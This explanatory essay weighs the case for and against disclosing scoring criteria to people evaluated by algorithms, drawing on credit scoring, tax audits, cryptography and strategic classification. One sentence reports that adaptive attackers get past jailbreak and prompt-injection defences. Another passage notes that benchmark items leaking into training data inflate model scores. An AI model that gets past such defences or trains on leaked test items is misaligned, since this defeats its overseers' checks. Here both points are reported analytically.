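# Disclosing Evaluation Criteria to Those Being Evaluated by AI Systems

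## What can be disclosed, and the case for and against

AI systems score loan applicants, job candidates, students' essays, web pages and other AI agents. Operators of these systems must decide how much of the scoring method to disclose to the people being scored. Lenders and tax authorities faced this choice long before machine learning, and many disclosed little for fear that people would "game the system". The opposing concern is that people cannot meet or challenge a standard they haven't been told.

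### The parts of an evaluation

When a bank uses a program to score loan applications, the *evaluator* is the bank together with the program, and the *evaluated party* is the applicant. The bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay, which is the *target quality*. It can't observe future repayment when the person applies, so it uses *proxies*, which are observable features that stand in for the target quality. These include how long the applicant has paid bills on time, how old their oldest credit account is, and how much of their income goes to debt. The *criteria* are the standards by which the bank judges, such as a long clean payment record and modest debts, and a written list of them is a *rubric*. The *decision rule* is the exact function that turns features into a verdict.

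Suppose the rule is this (the numbers are invented). An applicant gets two points for each month of on-time payments and one point for each month of age of the oldest account, counting up to 60 months for each. The program subtracts one point for each percentage point of income that goes to debt, and it approves anyone with 120 points or more. An applicant whose oldest account is three years old, who has made every payment on time and whose debt takes 20% of income gets 72 + 36 − 20 = 88 points, and the bank refuses the loan.

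A *strategic response* is any change in behaviour that the applicant makes to get a better score. It is *gaming* if it raises the score without raising the target quality, and *improvement* if it raises the score by raising that quality. Another year of punctual payments would bring this applicant to 124 points, and would probably also make them a better borrower.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) distinguish three gaps that the word "proxy" covers. First, the data may misstate the feature, as when a credit record shows a missed payment that never happened. Second, the features may predict the outcome badly. Third, the predicted outcome may itself be a stand-in. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) point out in *The Algorithm Game* that banks often measure credit risk by whether a borrower defaults or pays late within a fixed period. Applicants can sometimes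 exploit the first two gaps, but they cannot influence the third because the bank alone chooses what to predict. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that evaluators can generally reveal that choice without inviting gaming.

### Goodhart's law

The fear that people will game disclosed criteria rests on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised this into the version people now quote, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

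An example, again with invented figures, shows why. Of 1,000 applicants, half have an old, clean credit account, and 95% of them repay. The other half have no such account, and 70% of them repay. The account predicts repayment because, among people who weren't thinking about the score, the habits that produced the account also led them to repay. If 200 people from the second group then get an account without changing their habits, 700 people have one, and 615 of them, or about 88%, repay. The gap between the groups shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 18. If all 500 do the same, every applicant has an account, account holders repay at the average rate for all applicants, and the bank can no longer use the account to predict who will repay.

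This happens in American credit scoring. Scoring models have traditionally counted "authorized-user" accounts, which are cards that a person may use without being liable for the charges, as if they were the person's own. Lenders must by law consider accounts that spouses share, and credit records do not show which authorized users are spouses. So "credit repair" companies charge a fee to add a client, in name only, to a stranger's old and well-kept account. This practice, known as piggybacking, raises the client's score without changing their repayment behaviour. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites an estimate that a single added account moves 28% of borrowers rated "subprime" and 35% of those rated "near-prime" into a better credit band. Under the invented rule above, a five-year-old account would raise the refused applicant's score from 88 points to 160.

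Goodhart's law describes a tendency whose strength varies from proxy to proxy. Cofone and Strandburg explain this with signalling theory, the branch of game theory about how people convey information that others cannot check directly. A proxy stays informative if it is easy to acquire for people who have the target quality and hard for people who lack it. Ten years of one's own punctual payments fit that description, but a rented place on a stranger's account does not, because everyone pays the same fee for it.

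### A ladder of disclosure

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that "disclosing the algorithm" can mean many things, though people often debate it as if there were one thing to disclose. An evaluator chooses what to reveal, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. It could reveal the training data, the input variables, their relative influence, the objective or the source code. The table sets out possible levels of disclosure for the loan score. The last column gives a plausible allocation, but practice varies a good deal.

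| What the evaluator reveals | In the loan example | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| That a score exists | A program scored the application | The applicant and the public |
| Which factors count | Payment record, age of oldest account, debt compared with income | The applicant and the public |
| The weights | Two points per month of on-time payments, and so on | Auditors and officials; applicants and the public where gaming is hard |
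| The threshold | 120 points | Auditors and officials; applicants and the public where gaming is hard |
| The code | The program itself, including what it does with missing records | Auditors, an expert agency, a court |
| The test items | The questions, if the bank also gives applicants a quiz about money | Auditors beforehand; applicants only after the test |
| The reasons for one person's result | "Your oldest account is too new" | That applicant, and a court if the applicant sues |

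Evaluators differ in how much they disclose. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns to choose which ones to audit. People know that the score exists, but the agency keeps the formula secret and doesn't tell taxpayers even their own scores. Banks and credit bureaus commonly name the factors they use but withhold the exact weights. A refused applicant who knows only the factors can tell that an older account would help, but would need the weights and the threshold to work out whether one more year is enough.

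Test items and individual reasons do not rank neatly above the code. Test items matter where the evaluator sets a task instead of reading a record, as with school exams and with benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which developers compare AI models. An examiner can publish every criterion and still withhold the questions. If the questions leak, the damage is severe. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that once a benchmark's items have entered a model's training data, a high score shows only that the model can fill in between examples it already has. The reasons for an individual decision can be useful to the person they concern while revealing little about the general rule, although many applicants could reconstruct a fair part of it by comparing their reasons.

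Who receives the criteria matters as much as how much is disclosed. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg call disclosure to the public the gold standard because they think evaluators should answer to the public. But the public includes people who might game the rule and competitors who might copy it. Evaluators can instead disclose the rule to an intermediary, such as an independent auditor, an expert agency, or a court that reads it under a protective order, which forbids the parties to pass it on. Each can check the rule on the public's behalf without revealing it to applicants. However, an auditor who depends on the bank for fees has a reason to be lenient, and few people understand both lending and data science.

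An evaluator can also publish its error rates for each social group, a useful disclosure that sits outside the ladder. For a lender, these rates are how often it refuses people who would have repaid and how often it approves people who then default. Applicants can't use these figures to raise their scores, so Cofone and Strandburg would require evaluators to publish them for any socially important decision and would let bad figures trigger further disclosure.

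### The argument for secrecy

The case for keeping the decision rule secret has five premises.

1. If the evaluator reveals the rule, the people it evaluates will learn it well enough to act on it.
2. They can change the proxies cheaply, compared with what a better score is worth to them.
3. They will do so without changing the target quality.
4. Keeping the rule secret prevents this.
5. The harm from the resulting wrong verdicts outweighs whatever good disclosure would do.

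The first four are empirical. The fifth depends partly on the amount of harm and good, but it also requires a moral judgment about how to weigh a bank's losses or a tax cheat's escape against an honest person's interest in knowing the rule. People who make the argument rarely spell out this comparison, as Cofone and Strandburg complain.

Many institutions have argued that disclosure would help people game their evaluations. The IRS defends its secrecy by saying that any disclosure would help evaders, and judges have accepted that releasing people's audit scores could help them avoid an audit. Credit bureaus warn that applicants would hide risky behaviour. When the Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation, asked a group of car insurers for their scoring models, the insurers successfully refused, citing trade secrecy and a public interest in confidentiality.

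The empirical premises hold better for some rules than for others. One premise is that people will learn the rule. The standard theory assumes that they know it completely, but *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a review of that theory, remarks that in reality they seldom do. Even someone who has the formula may find a model with hundreds of features hard to exploit, because raising the score can require many coordinated changes.

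How easily a person can game an evaluation depends on the proxy and the tactic. Bambauer and Zarsky list four tactics: avoiding the evaluation altogether, changing one's conduct, falsifying the inputs, and flooding the system with misleading data. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) think that changing one's conduct is the only tactic that disclosure makes much worse in most settings. Banks can check a stated income against other records, and an application form that asks for income already reveals that income counts. Some features are hard to game with any tactic. An applicant cannot change her age, and she would have to move house to change her postcode.

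The third premise fails whenever the easiest way to raise the score is to become a better borrower. Someone who starts paying punctually after learning that lenders reward it has responded strategically and is now a better risk. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) describes a mathematical model in which a firm can gain from revealing its rule even when everyone can game one of the features with almost no effort. Once the easily gamed feature no longer holds weaker candidates back, they may put more effort into the feature that affects real quality.

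Evaluators usually vouch for these premises themselves, and they have private reasons to prefer secrecy. Weak proxies are the easiest to game and the most embarrassing to reveal, so a bank with a poor model has both a real gaming problem and a good excuse for hiding the model. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want regulators to demand evidence. They concede that secrecy is sometimes best for society, when a more accurate rule that nobody could game would cost too much to build.

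### The argument for disclosure

The opposing case has four premises.

1. People cannot deliberately meet a standard, or plan for it, unless they know what it is.
2. They cannot effectively contest a verdict, or the rule behind it, unless they know the grounds.
3. People ought to be able to meet, plan for and contest the standards that decide important things in their lives.
4. Secrecy leaks anyway, so the evaluator gets little protection in exchange for these losses.

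The third premise is moral and the rest are empirical. The first is close to a truism, but how much it matters in practice depends on what the rule contains. Knowing the factors helps the applicant with a three-year-old account, who can wait a year, but it doesn't help someone improve a score that depends on features she cannot change.

Disclosure may help people contest an evaluation even when they cannot game it. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer whose hiring program prefers tall candidates for a job restocking shelves. A candidate who is five foot one cannot game that rule, so telling her about it does not make the program less accurate. It also lets her reply that short people are quicker at the lower shelves. Similarly, a loan applicant whose record contains a stranger's missed payment cannot correct the entry until someone shows it to her.

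The moral premise is harder to argue about, because people who accept it can still disagree about how much it should count. Bambauer and Zarsky name four values at stake when people game an evaluation and evaluators respond, but decline to rank them: autonomy, accuracy, fairness in who gains and loses, and avoiding wasted effort on both sides. Someone could hold that applicants have a strong claim to know how a bank judges them and that tax evaders have almost no claim to know how the IRS picks its audits, but they would have to explain why the honest taxpayer's claim is overridden too.

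Some evidence supports the premise about leaks. Uber drivers used online forums to share what they had noticed about the company's hidden system for assigning work, then acted together to exploit it. But Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the system to close them, so secrecy still had some value to the company despite the leaks. The premise is also in tension with the first two, because if everyone found out the rule anyway, nobody would suffer from not knowing it. The claims are consistent only if leaks reach some people and miss others, which seems likely. Gaming takes information, time and money, and Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to be better at it in general, though poorer people sometimes have more time or stronger motives. If the rule leaked mainly to applicants who can pay for advice, the bank would have gamed scores and the remaining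 applicants still wouldn't know what to work on.

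## Kerckhoffs's principle and what should stay secret

Cryptographers expect their methods to leak and try to design ciphers that stay secure anyway. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for this in an 1883 article on military cryptography, which listed six requirements for a cipher that armies could rely on when sending orders by telegraph. One was that the system must not need secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version: the security of a cipher must depend only on the choice of its key, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. In a simple substitution cipher, for example, the method is to swap each letter for another, and the key is the table of swaps. An enemy who knows the method would still have about 400 trillion trillion possible tables to choose from.

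Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumed that the enemy "knows the system being used". Shannon called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because an enemy will probably find out any system eventually. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) applied the same idea to computers under the name "open design". They wanted protection to depend on who holds a key or password, and never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.

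A designer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing anything. Governments keep secret many of the ciphers that protect classified information, possibly as an extra precaution for designs that would be secure even if they were known. Cryptographers object to "security through obscurity", relying on the secrecy of the design.

A design leaks because many people have to handle it. Kerckhoffs complained about secret codebooks and devices because an army could lose them in any battle their holders fought. Replacing a design means inventing a new one and distributing it to everybody, whereas replacing a key can be as easy as agreeing on a new word. Kerckhoffs also required that correspondents be able to change the key at will, which Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who cite his principle often forget. He didn't expect armies to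 manage frequent changes in a long campaign, though, so he wanted ciphers that were strong without them.

A key must also be hard to guess. Saltzer and Schroeder count 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in under half a second. Even a huge number of possible keys may not be enough if an attacker can work out the key from the messages. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of an intercepted English message usually determine the table of a substitution cipher, because English is regular.

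Finally, if the design isn't secret, many reviewers can look for flaws without endangering the system, and sceptical users can check it for themselves.

### Applying the principle to scoring

Someone who wanted evaluators to disclose their decision rules might argue as follows.

1. A good cipher stays secure when enemies know its design.
2. Designs leak, so whatever must stay secret should be small and easy to replace.
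3. Outsiders who inspect a design find flaws in it.
4. Decision rules are like ciphers in these respects.
5. So evaluators should publish their decision rules, and will lose nothing by doing so.

The statements about ciphers are sound, but the comparison with decision rules is only partly right. Someone who knows how a good cipher works still can't read the message without the key, whereas the invented loan rule has no separate key. Once the refused applicant learns that being added to a stranger's five-year-old account would raise their score by 72 points, they know all they need to beat the rule. Shannon observed that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, and the same is true of a published scoring formula.

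The bank would lose little by publishing its rule if the proxies were hard to fake, but the rule could lose most of its accuracy if they were easy to fake. A cryptographer whose cipher fails Kerckhoffs's test can usually switch to a stronger one, but the bank may have no better proxies to use.

Weights make a poor key, though a defender of secrecy could call them one, since Shannon treats any uncertainty about the system as part of the key. In a substitution cipher every table is as good as every other, so the army can change the table without weakening the cipher. A bank chooses its weights because they predict repayment, and other weights predict it worse. Suppose the bank responds to a leak by swapping two of them, so that a month of on-time payments earns one point and a month of account age earns two. An applicant has a five-year-old account, paid on time in only 30 of its 60 months,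 and has debt that takes 20% of income. Under the original rule they get 60 + 60 − 20 = 100 points, and the bank refuses them. Under the new one they get 30 + 120 − 20 = 130 points, and the bank approves a person who missed half their payments. Applicants could also still raise their scores by renting a place on a stranger's account.

Frequent changes would also be unfair to applicants who had spent a year working towards the old standard. Weights leak through ordinary use, as a cipher does through intercepted messages. If the bank tells applicants their scores, two people whose records differ only by a month of account age can work out the weight on account age from the difference in their scores. Making one such comparison for each factor reveals all three weights.

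The benefits of inspection carry over better. An outsider might notice that the loan program treats a missing record as a missed payment, and the bank could then fix the error. A bank can get some of this benefit by showing the program to auditors in confidence, but the auditors may not include the people who know about a particular error. Evaluators also need to test their systems against informed opponents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past protections against jailbreaks (prompts that make an AI model break its rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions in material the model reads), even where those protections had looked strong against attackers who did not know them.

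Saltzer and Schroeder said their principles work best as warnings. A design that violates one deserves careful review, but the violation may turn out not to matter. It seems right to treat a secret decision rule the same way. The bank should be able to explain what would go wrong if the weights leaked, and why it can't build a rule that would still work after a leak.

### When disclosure helps security

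Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, tried to state the conditions more exactly in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004). He starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity", from computer-security experts, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. Swire thinks that whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The table gives his four cases, with an example from scoring added to each.

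| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Example from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | A lender's error rates for each social group |
| High | Low | Military | Which tax returns the authority will audit this year |
| High | High | Information sharing | How credit-repair companies place clients on strangers' accounts |
| Low | Low | Public domain | The fact that lenders look at payment records |

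Advocates of open-source software assume that disclosure hardly helps attackers, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to other people. Swire argues that one or more of these assumptions often fails. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* provides evidence against the first by comparing attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack. However, a software flaw gives attackers a ready-made method, so publishing one is closer to publishing a trick for beating the loan score than to publishing the criteria.

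How well secrecy protects a defense depends heavily on how often attackers can try to breach it. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a defender who digs a pit in a path and covers it with leaves. The pit will probably catch the first trespasser, but a trespasser who escapes knows where it is and can tell others. The defender can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. A hidden camera stays useful longer, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without noticing it. Swire thinks secrecy is poor protection for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption because attackers can easily probe them many times.

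The security practitioner Dave Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected to one of Swire's examples, arguing that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's computer and the attacker has only occasional access. Evaluations also differ in how often people can attempt them. Suppose a cut-off could be any of 128 values, and a person who can vary their own score at will learns only whether each attempt passed. They can find the cut-off in seven attempts by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Someone who publishes web pages and watches their search ranking could do this in weeks. A borrower who applies twice a year would need three and a half years, unless many borrowers pooled their results.

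An evaluator will rarely know how fast people are learning its rules. A reader of Swire's working draft argued on the Shostack + Friends Blog that how much an attacker learns from each attempt is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. An evaluator who underestimates this will keep trusting a rule after people have worked it out.

Swire's model also needs care here because it has only attackers and defenders. An army loses whenever the enemy reads its orders, but a bank gains when applicants respond to its lending rule by becoming more creditworthy. If the bank treats every applicant who responds to the rule as an attacker, it will overestimate the harm of disclosure. It may also overlook the errors caused by making people guess a hidden rule, which researchers measure as the "price of opacity."

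### What could serve as the key

Evaluators can publish their criteria more safely if they keep something else secret. Like a cipher's key, this secret should be hard to guess and easy to replace, and replacing it should not make the evaluation less accurate.

*Held-out items* come close. These are test questions or cases that the examiner keeps secret even though the criteria are public. Suppose an examiner publishes a syllabus of 100 topics and draws ten of them at random for the exam. A student who has learned 60 topics can expect to answer six questions. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, so the student has almost no chance of guessing the set and can raise the expected mark only by learning more of the syllabus. If the questions leak, a student can get full marks by learning just those ten topics. The examiner can then draw another ten, and the new exam will measure the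 same knowledge as well as the old one would have, whereas a bank that changes its weights can't be sure the new ones will work as well as the old.

The people who print and deliver the questions may have their own reasons to leak them, though. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who found that some teachers, under pressure to raise test scores, obtained copies of exams before the test date or taught students the answers to exact questions. Test-takers also remember questions, so a question becomes less secret each time it is used. Kerckhoffs made a similar point about keys, noting that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every later message that uses the same key. Examiners therefore need a steady supply of new questions, as do developers who keep secret tests for AI agents.

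Held-out items protect only against people who prepare for particular questions. If a marker gives higher marks to longer essays, students can pad every essay without knowing the question. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this, so the examiner would have to fix the marking.

*Random audits* apply the same idea to records and conduct. A tax authority can publish all its rules and choose which returns to check by random draw. Knowing last year's draw doesn't help anyone predict this year's. The formula the IRS uses to score returns is a weaker secret, since an evader who learned it could use it until the agency changed it. But random audits direct most of the authority's effort at honest people, and they deter cheating only if the audit rate or the penalty is high. If a false deduction saves 1,000 dollars and the authority audits 2% of returns, the penalty has to exceed 50,000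 dollars to make cheating unprofitable on average, even if every audit finds the false deduction. At a 10% audit rate, it has to exceed 10,000 dollars. An authority can use a score to choose most audits and a random draw to choose the rest, so that no one can be certain of avoiding an audit.

Evaluators can also rely on *data that the evaluated party cannot alter*, which need no secrecy. If the bank counted only accounts for which the applicant is liable, being added to a stranger's card would earn no points, and the refused applicant would stay at 88 even if they knew the rule. This is often the best protection where it is available. American lenders can't fully adopt it because of the law on spouses' shared accounts, and some data that nobody can alter leave people with nothing to improve.

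### Lazear's model of hidden and announced tests

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) argues that whether an evaluator should keep a key of this kind secret depends on how hard it is for people to do what the evaluator wants. He compares exams to police patrols.

Suppose a road is ten miles long, and a single patrol covers one mile of it and fines anyone it catches speeding 100. Drivers know that the patrol exists. If the police hide its location, the chance that it is on any given mile is 0.1, so the expected fine for speeding there is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Drivers who gain only 5 from speeding on a mile will then obey the limit on all ten miles. If the police announce where the patrol is, the same drivers will slow down on that mile and speed on the other nine.

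Now suppose that drivers gain 20 from speeding on a mile. If the police hide the patrol, the expected fine of 10 is too low to deter speeding anywhere. If they announce its location, drivers face a certain fine of 100 on that mile and obey the limit only there.

The police could also take a middle course and announce that the patrol is somewhere in a particular four-mile stretch, without revealing the exact mile. The expected fine in that stretch is 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is enough to deter even the drivers who gain 20.

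| Gain from speeding on a mile | Miles of compliance if the patrol is hidden | If the exact mile is announced | If a four-mile stretch is announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Police can concentrate their effort in time as well. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of unusually heavy enforcement. In the example, sending out three patrols every third day instead of one a day raises the expected fine on that day to 30. If drivers know that a crackdown is on, those who gain 20 from speeding will obey the limit on all ten miles that day, whereas a single hidden patrol every day would never deter them.

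The same reasoning applies to exams, with ten topics in place of the ten miles and one question in place of the patrol. A student who gets the question wrong loses 100 units. Failing to learn a topic corresponds to speeding, and the effort saved corresponds to the gain from speeding. If the examiner keeps the question secret, learning a topic is worth 10 units on average. A student who needs 5 units of effort to learn a topic will learn all ten, and one who needs 20 will learn none. If the examiner announces the topic, both students will learn only that one. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to people for whom learning takes a lot of effort.

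Most classes contain both kinds of student. With these numbers, secrecy produces more total learning whenever more than one student in ten is a fast learner, but the slow learners then learn nothing. The examiner can do better by splitting the stakes. Suppose 30 of the 100 depends on a question about an announced topic and 70 on a secret question about one of the other nine. Learning each of those nine topics is then worth 70 ÷ 9, or about 7.8. The fast learners still learn all ten topics, and the slow learners now learn the announced one. This supports telling students which essentials the exam will certainly cover and sampling the rest of the syllabus.

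In every version of the example, the police publish the speed limit and hide at most the patrol's position. The model doesn't support hiding the limit, since drivers can't deliberately obey a limit they don't know. The result also depends on people knowing roughly how likely they are to be checked. If drivers share the patrol's position by phone, a hidden patrol will soon become an announced one. The exam version also assumes that students can answer a question only by learning the topic. If an easier trick earns the same mark, students may use it whether or not they know the question in advance.

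## Telling gaming from improvement

Gaming and improvement can have the same motive and produce the same score. A student who learns a topic only because it will be on the exam has still improved. So whether disclosure does harm or good depends largely on whether it makes gaming or improvement more attractive.

### Causes and correlates

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that changing something that causes the target quality can improve it, whereas changing something that merely accompanies the quality only games the score. In their example, a software company's hiring program counts applicants' contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who find this out contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, these applicants will improve. If good engineers simply tend to contribute, the extra contributions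 will raise applicants' scores but not their skill. The company's past records could look the same either way, because in both cases contributors are better engineers on average.

To judge a decision rule, Miller and colleagues compare the average quality of the people it scores before and after they respond to it:

improvement = average quality after people respond − average quality before

Under this definition, a rule encourages improvement if the result is positive and gaming otherwise. Because the result is an average, a rule can pass the test while most people game it. If 300 of 1,000 applicants raise their skill by 10 points and the other 700 only pad their records, average skill still rises by 3 points. The paper therefore gives a second definition that applies the same comparison to people with a particular set of features.

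An evaluator can encourage improvement even by scoring something that doesn't cause it. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, for example, but exams get students to study when studying is the easiest way to raise the mark. Miller and colleagues make this point with a mathematical example, which is easier to follow with some numbers filled in. An employer hires on a test score alone. Each unit of practice raises an applicant's skill by one, and each extra test point is worth 1 to the applicant. On the same scale, adding *x* units of practice and *z* test points takes *x*² − *xz* + *z*²/2 of effort, where the middle term means that practice makes test points easier to get. An applicant who doesn't practise does best by adding one test point, which takes 0.5 of effort and leaves a net gain of 0.5. The best option overall is to add one unit of practice and two test points, which takes 1 of effort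 and leaves a net gain of 1. The applicant's skill therefore rises by one, although the employer never looks at practice.

If learning test tricks gets in the way of practice, the middle term becomes +*xz*. The applicant then does best by adding two test points and cutting practice by one unit, and skill falls by one. The employer's rule is the same in both versions, so nobody could predict the response from the rule alone.

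Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules to encourage improvement requires causal knowledge. They imagine a procedure that finds such a rule whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. Suppose two variables, such as contributions and skill, are directly linked, and people can directly change only their contributions. The procedure will find a rule that raises skill if contributions affect skill, and will report failure if skill affects contributions. The proof assumes that people can always use a cause to improve its effect. Anyone with the procedure could therefore find the direction of every link, which is generally impossible from observational data alone.

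An evaluator can still tell gaming from improvement by experiment, but a bank can't infer from a strong correlation that publishing a factor will produce better borrowers. Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds as though it should.

### How the weights decide between study and cheating

An evaluator who knows the causes can still encourage cheating by choosing the wrong weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a teacher who grades an exam and homework, and who sees the marks but not how students earned them. Suppose a student can spend each hour in one of three ways:

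| Hour spent on | Points added to the exam | Points added to homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the exam | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

Studying can raise the final grade more than cheating on the exam or copying homework does, because it raises both marks, while cheating and copying each raise one mark faster. Let *w* be the exam's share of the final grade, so that homework's share is 1 − *w*. An hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, and so adds 2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 points to the grade, whatever *w* is. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the exam mark, and so adds 3*w* to the grade, which is less than 2 only if *w* is below 2/3. An hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark, and so adds 3(1 − *w*) to the grade, which is less than 2 only if *w* is above 1/3. Studying therefore raises the grade most only if the exam counts for between a third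 and two-thirds of it.

| Exam's weight | Grade points from an hour of study | From an hour of cheating | From an hour of copying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Copying |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Studying |
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Cheating |

At a weight of 50%, combining cheating and copying is less effective than studying. Ten hours split evenly between cheating and copying add 15 points to each mark, while ten hours of study add 20.

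The same kind of announcement from the teacher would lead to study in one of the three cases and dishonesty in the other two. Its effect also depends on what students believed beforehand. If a student thinks the exam counts for 80% and the teacher announces that it counts for 50%, the student has a reason to stop cheating and study. If the student had guessed 50% and the true weight is 80%, the announcement gives the student a reason to cheat instead of studying.

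Kleinberg and Raghavan see a similar pattern in restaurant rankings. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in there, but better food would bring in both good reviews and visitors. A review site that balances the two measures makes better food a better investment.

Sometimes no weights will make study the student's best option. In the example, matching the effect of an hour's study dishonestly takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. That is more than an hour, so the teacher can find weights that favour study. But if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour's study in 48 minutes. Studying would then be better than cheating only if the exam's weight were below 40%, and better than copying only if it were above 60%. No weight meets both conditions, so the teacher would have to make dishonesty harder instead. If stricter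 supervision cut the gain from cheating to 1 point an hour, any exam weight above 60% would work.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this for any number of activities and marks. If a student can swap the activities the teacher wants for others that take less effort and leave every mark at least as high, no rule that rewards higher marks can get the student to do the wanted activities. If no such swap exists, the teacher can always get the result with a weighted sum of the marks (strictly, of the features the evaluator observes), and a computer can find suitable weights efficiently. So an evaluator can encourage the right kind of effort without a complicated formula, which helps disclosure because a weighted sum is much easier for people to understand.

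The result assumes that the student has a fixed amount of effort to allocate, cares only about the score and chooses rationally. It also assumes that effort turns into marks predictably, with constant or diminishing returns, and that the teacher knows the rates. That last assumption is hard to meet, for the reasons Miller and colleagues give.

The result also applies to only one student at a time. Suppose a classmate gains only 1 point on each mark from an hour of study, but gains as much as anyone from cheating and copying. This classmate can match the hour of study with 40 minutes of cheating and copying, so no weights will make studying the best choice, even if a 50% weight does so for everyone else.

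### When gaming does harm

Gaming doesn't always make verdicts worse. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure can seriously increase the threat of harmful gaming only under four conditions:

1. The proxies are weak, so a person can have the feature without having the quality.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
3. Changing those features is worth the cost, both one at a time and in whatever combination the score requires.
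4. The changes raise the score without making the person more deserving.

Paying to be added to a stranger's credit account meets all four conditions. A year of on-time payments does not meet the fourth, and an applicant's age does not meet the second. If any condition is not met, Cofone and Strandburg would discount the argument that disclosure encourages gaming.

They describe how people's strategic responses can benefit society, either by making people more deserving, as with the punctual payer, or by correcting the algorithm's error. Suppose a parole board wants to release prisoners who won't commit violent crimes, but its program predicts whether they will be arrested for any crime. A prisoner with a drug addiction is likely to be arrested again for drugs but unlikely to hurt anyone. If the prisoner hides the addiction, the program wrongly predicts no further arrest, and the board releases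 someone it would want to release.

This lie counts as gaming because it doesn't make the prisoner less likely to be violent. But it does make the verdict more accurate. An evaluator therefore needs to ask separately whether a response raised the target quality and whether it led to a better decision.

Cofone and Strandburg admit that this kind of error correction is controversial. A violent prisoner can tell the same lie as a harmless one. Suppose the program would keep 100 addicted prisoners in jail, 80 of whom would never be violent. If all 100 hide their addiction, the board correctly releases those 80 and mistakenly releases 20 who are dangerous. Their example of job applicants who change their names to avoid racial bias is more convincing, because a name has no bearing on how well someone will do the job.

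Evaluators can often do better by replacing the proxy. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a software company that looks for job candidates who subscribe to computer magazines. Anyone who learned this could buy a subscription. If the company used grades in software engineering courses instead, it could check them with the university, and publishing the new criterion would encourage candidates to learn the subject.

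### Hard cases

Test preparation includes both gaming and improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, from working harder to cheating. The kinds in between are harder to classify. In reallocation, for example, teachers or pupils spend more of their time on the material that is tested. A pupil who moves ten hours from untested geometry to tested algebra will know more algebra and less geometry. That is improvement if the school cares only about algebra, but perhaps not if it cares about mathematics as a whole.

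Coaching pupils in the format of a mathematics test teaches them no mathematics, but it can make the result more accurate for a pupil who knows the material and has never seen a multiple-choice paper. Giving everyone a sample paper would help such pupils without favouring those who can pay for a coach.

Rewording a truthful CV to match a filter leaves the applicant's skills unchanged, so it is gaming by definition. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives targeting keywords in CVs as an example of gaming. But such rewording may well make the filter more accurate. Suppose 200 people apply for a job that requires experience of managing budgets, and 100 of them have it. The filter accepts only CVs that contain the phrase "budget management", which 60 of the experienced applicants and none of the others use. While the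 phrase is secret, the filter wrongly rejects 40 people. If the employer publishes it, all 100 experienced applicants can truthfully include it. If they all do, and 20 of the others include it falsely, the filter makes 20 errors instead of 40. If 60 of the others include it, the filter makes 60 errors. So the effect of disclosure depends on how many people lie, and an employer can discourage lying by checking references.

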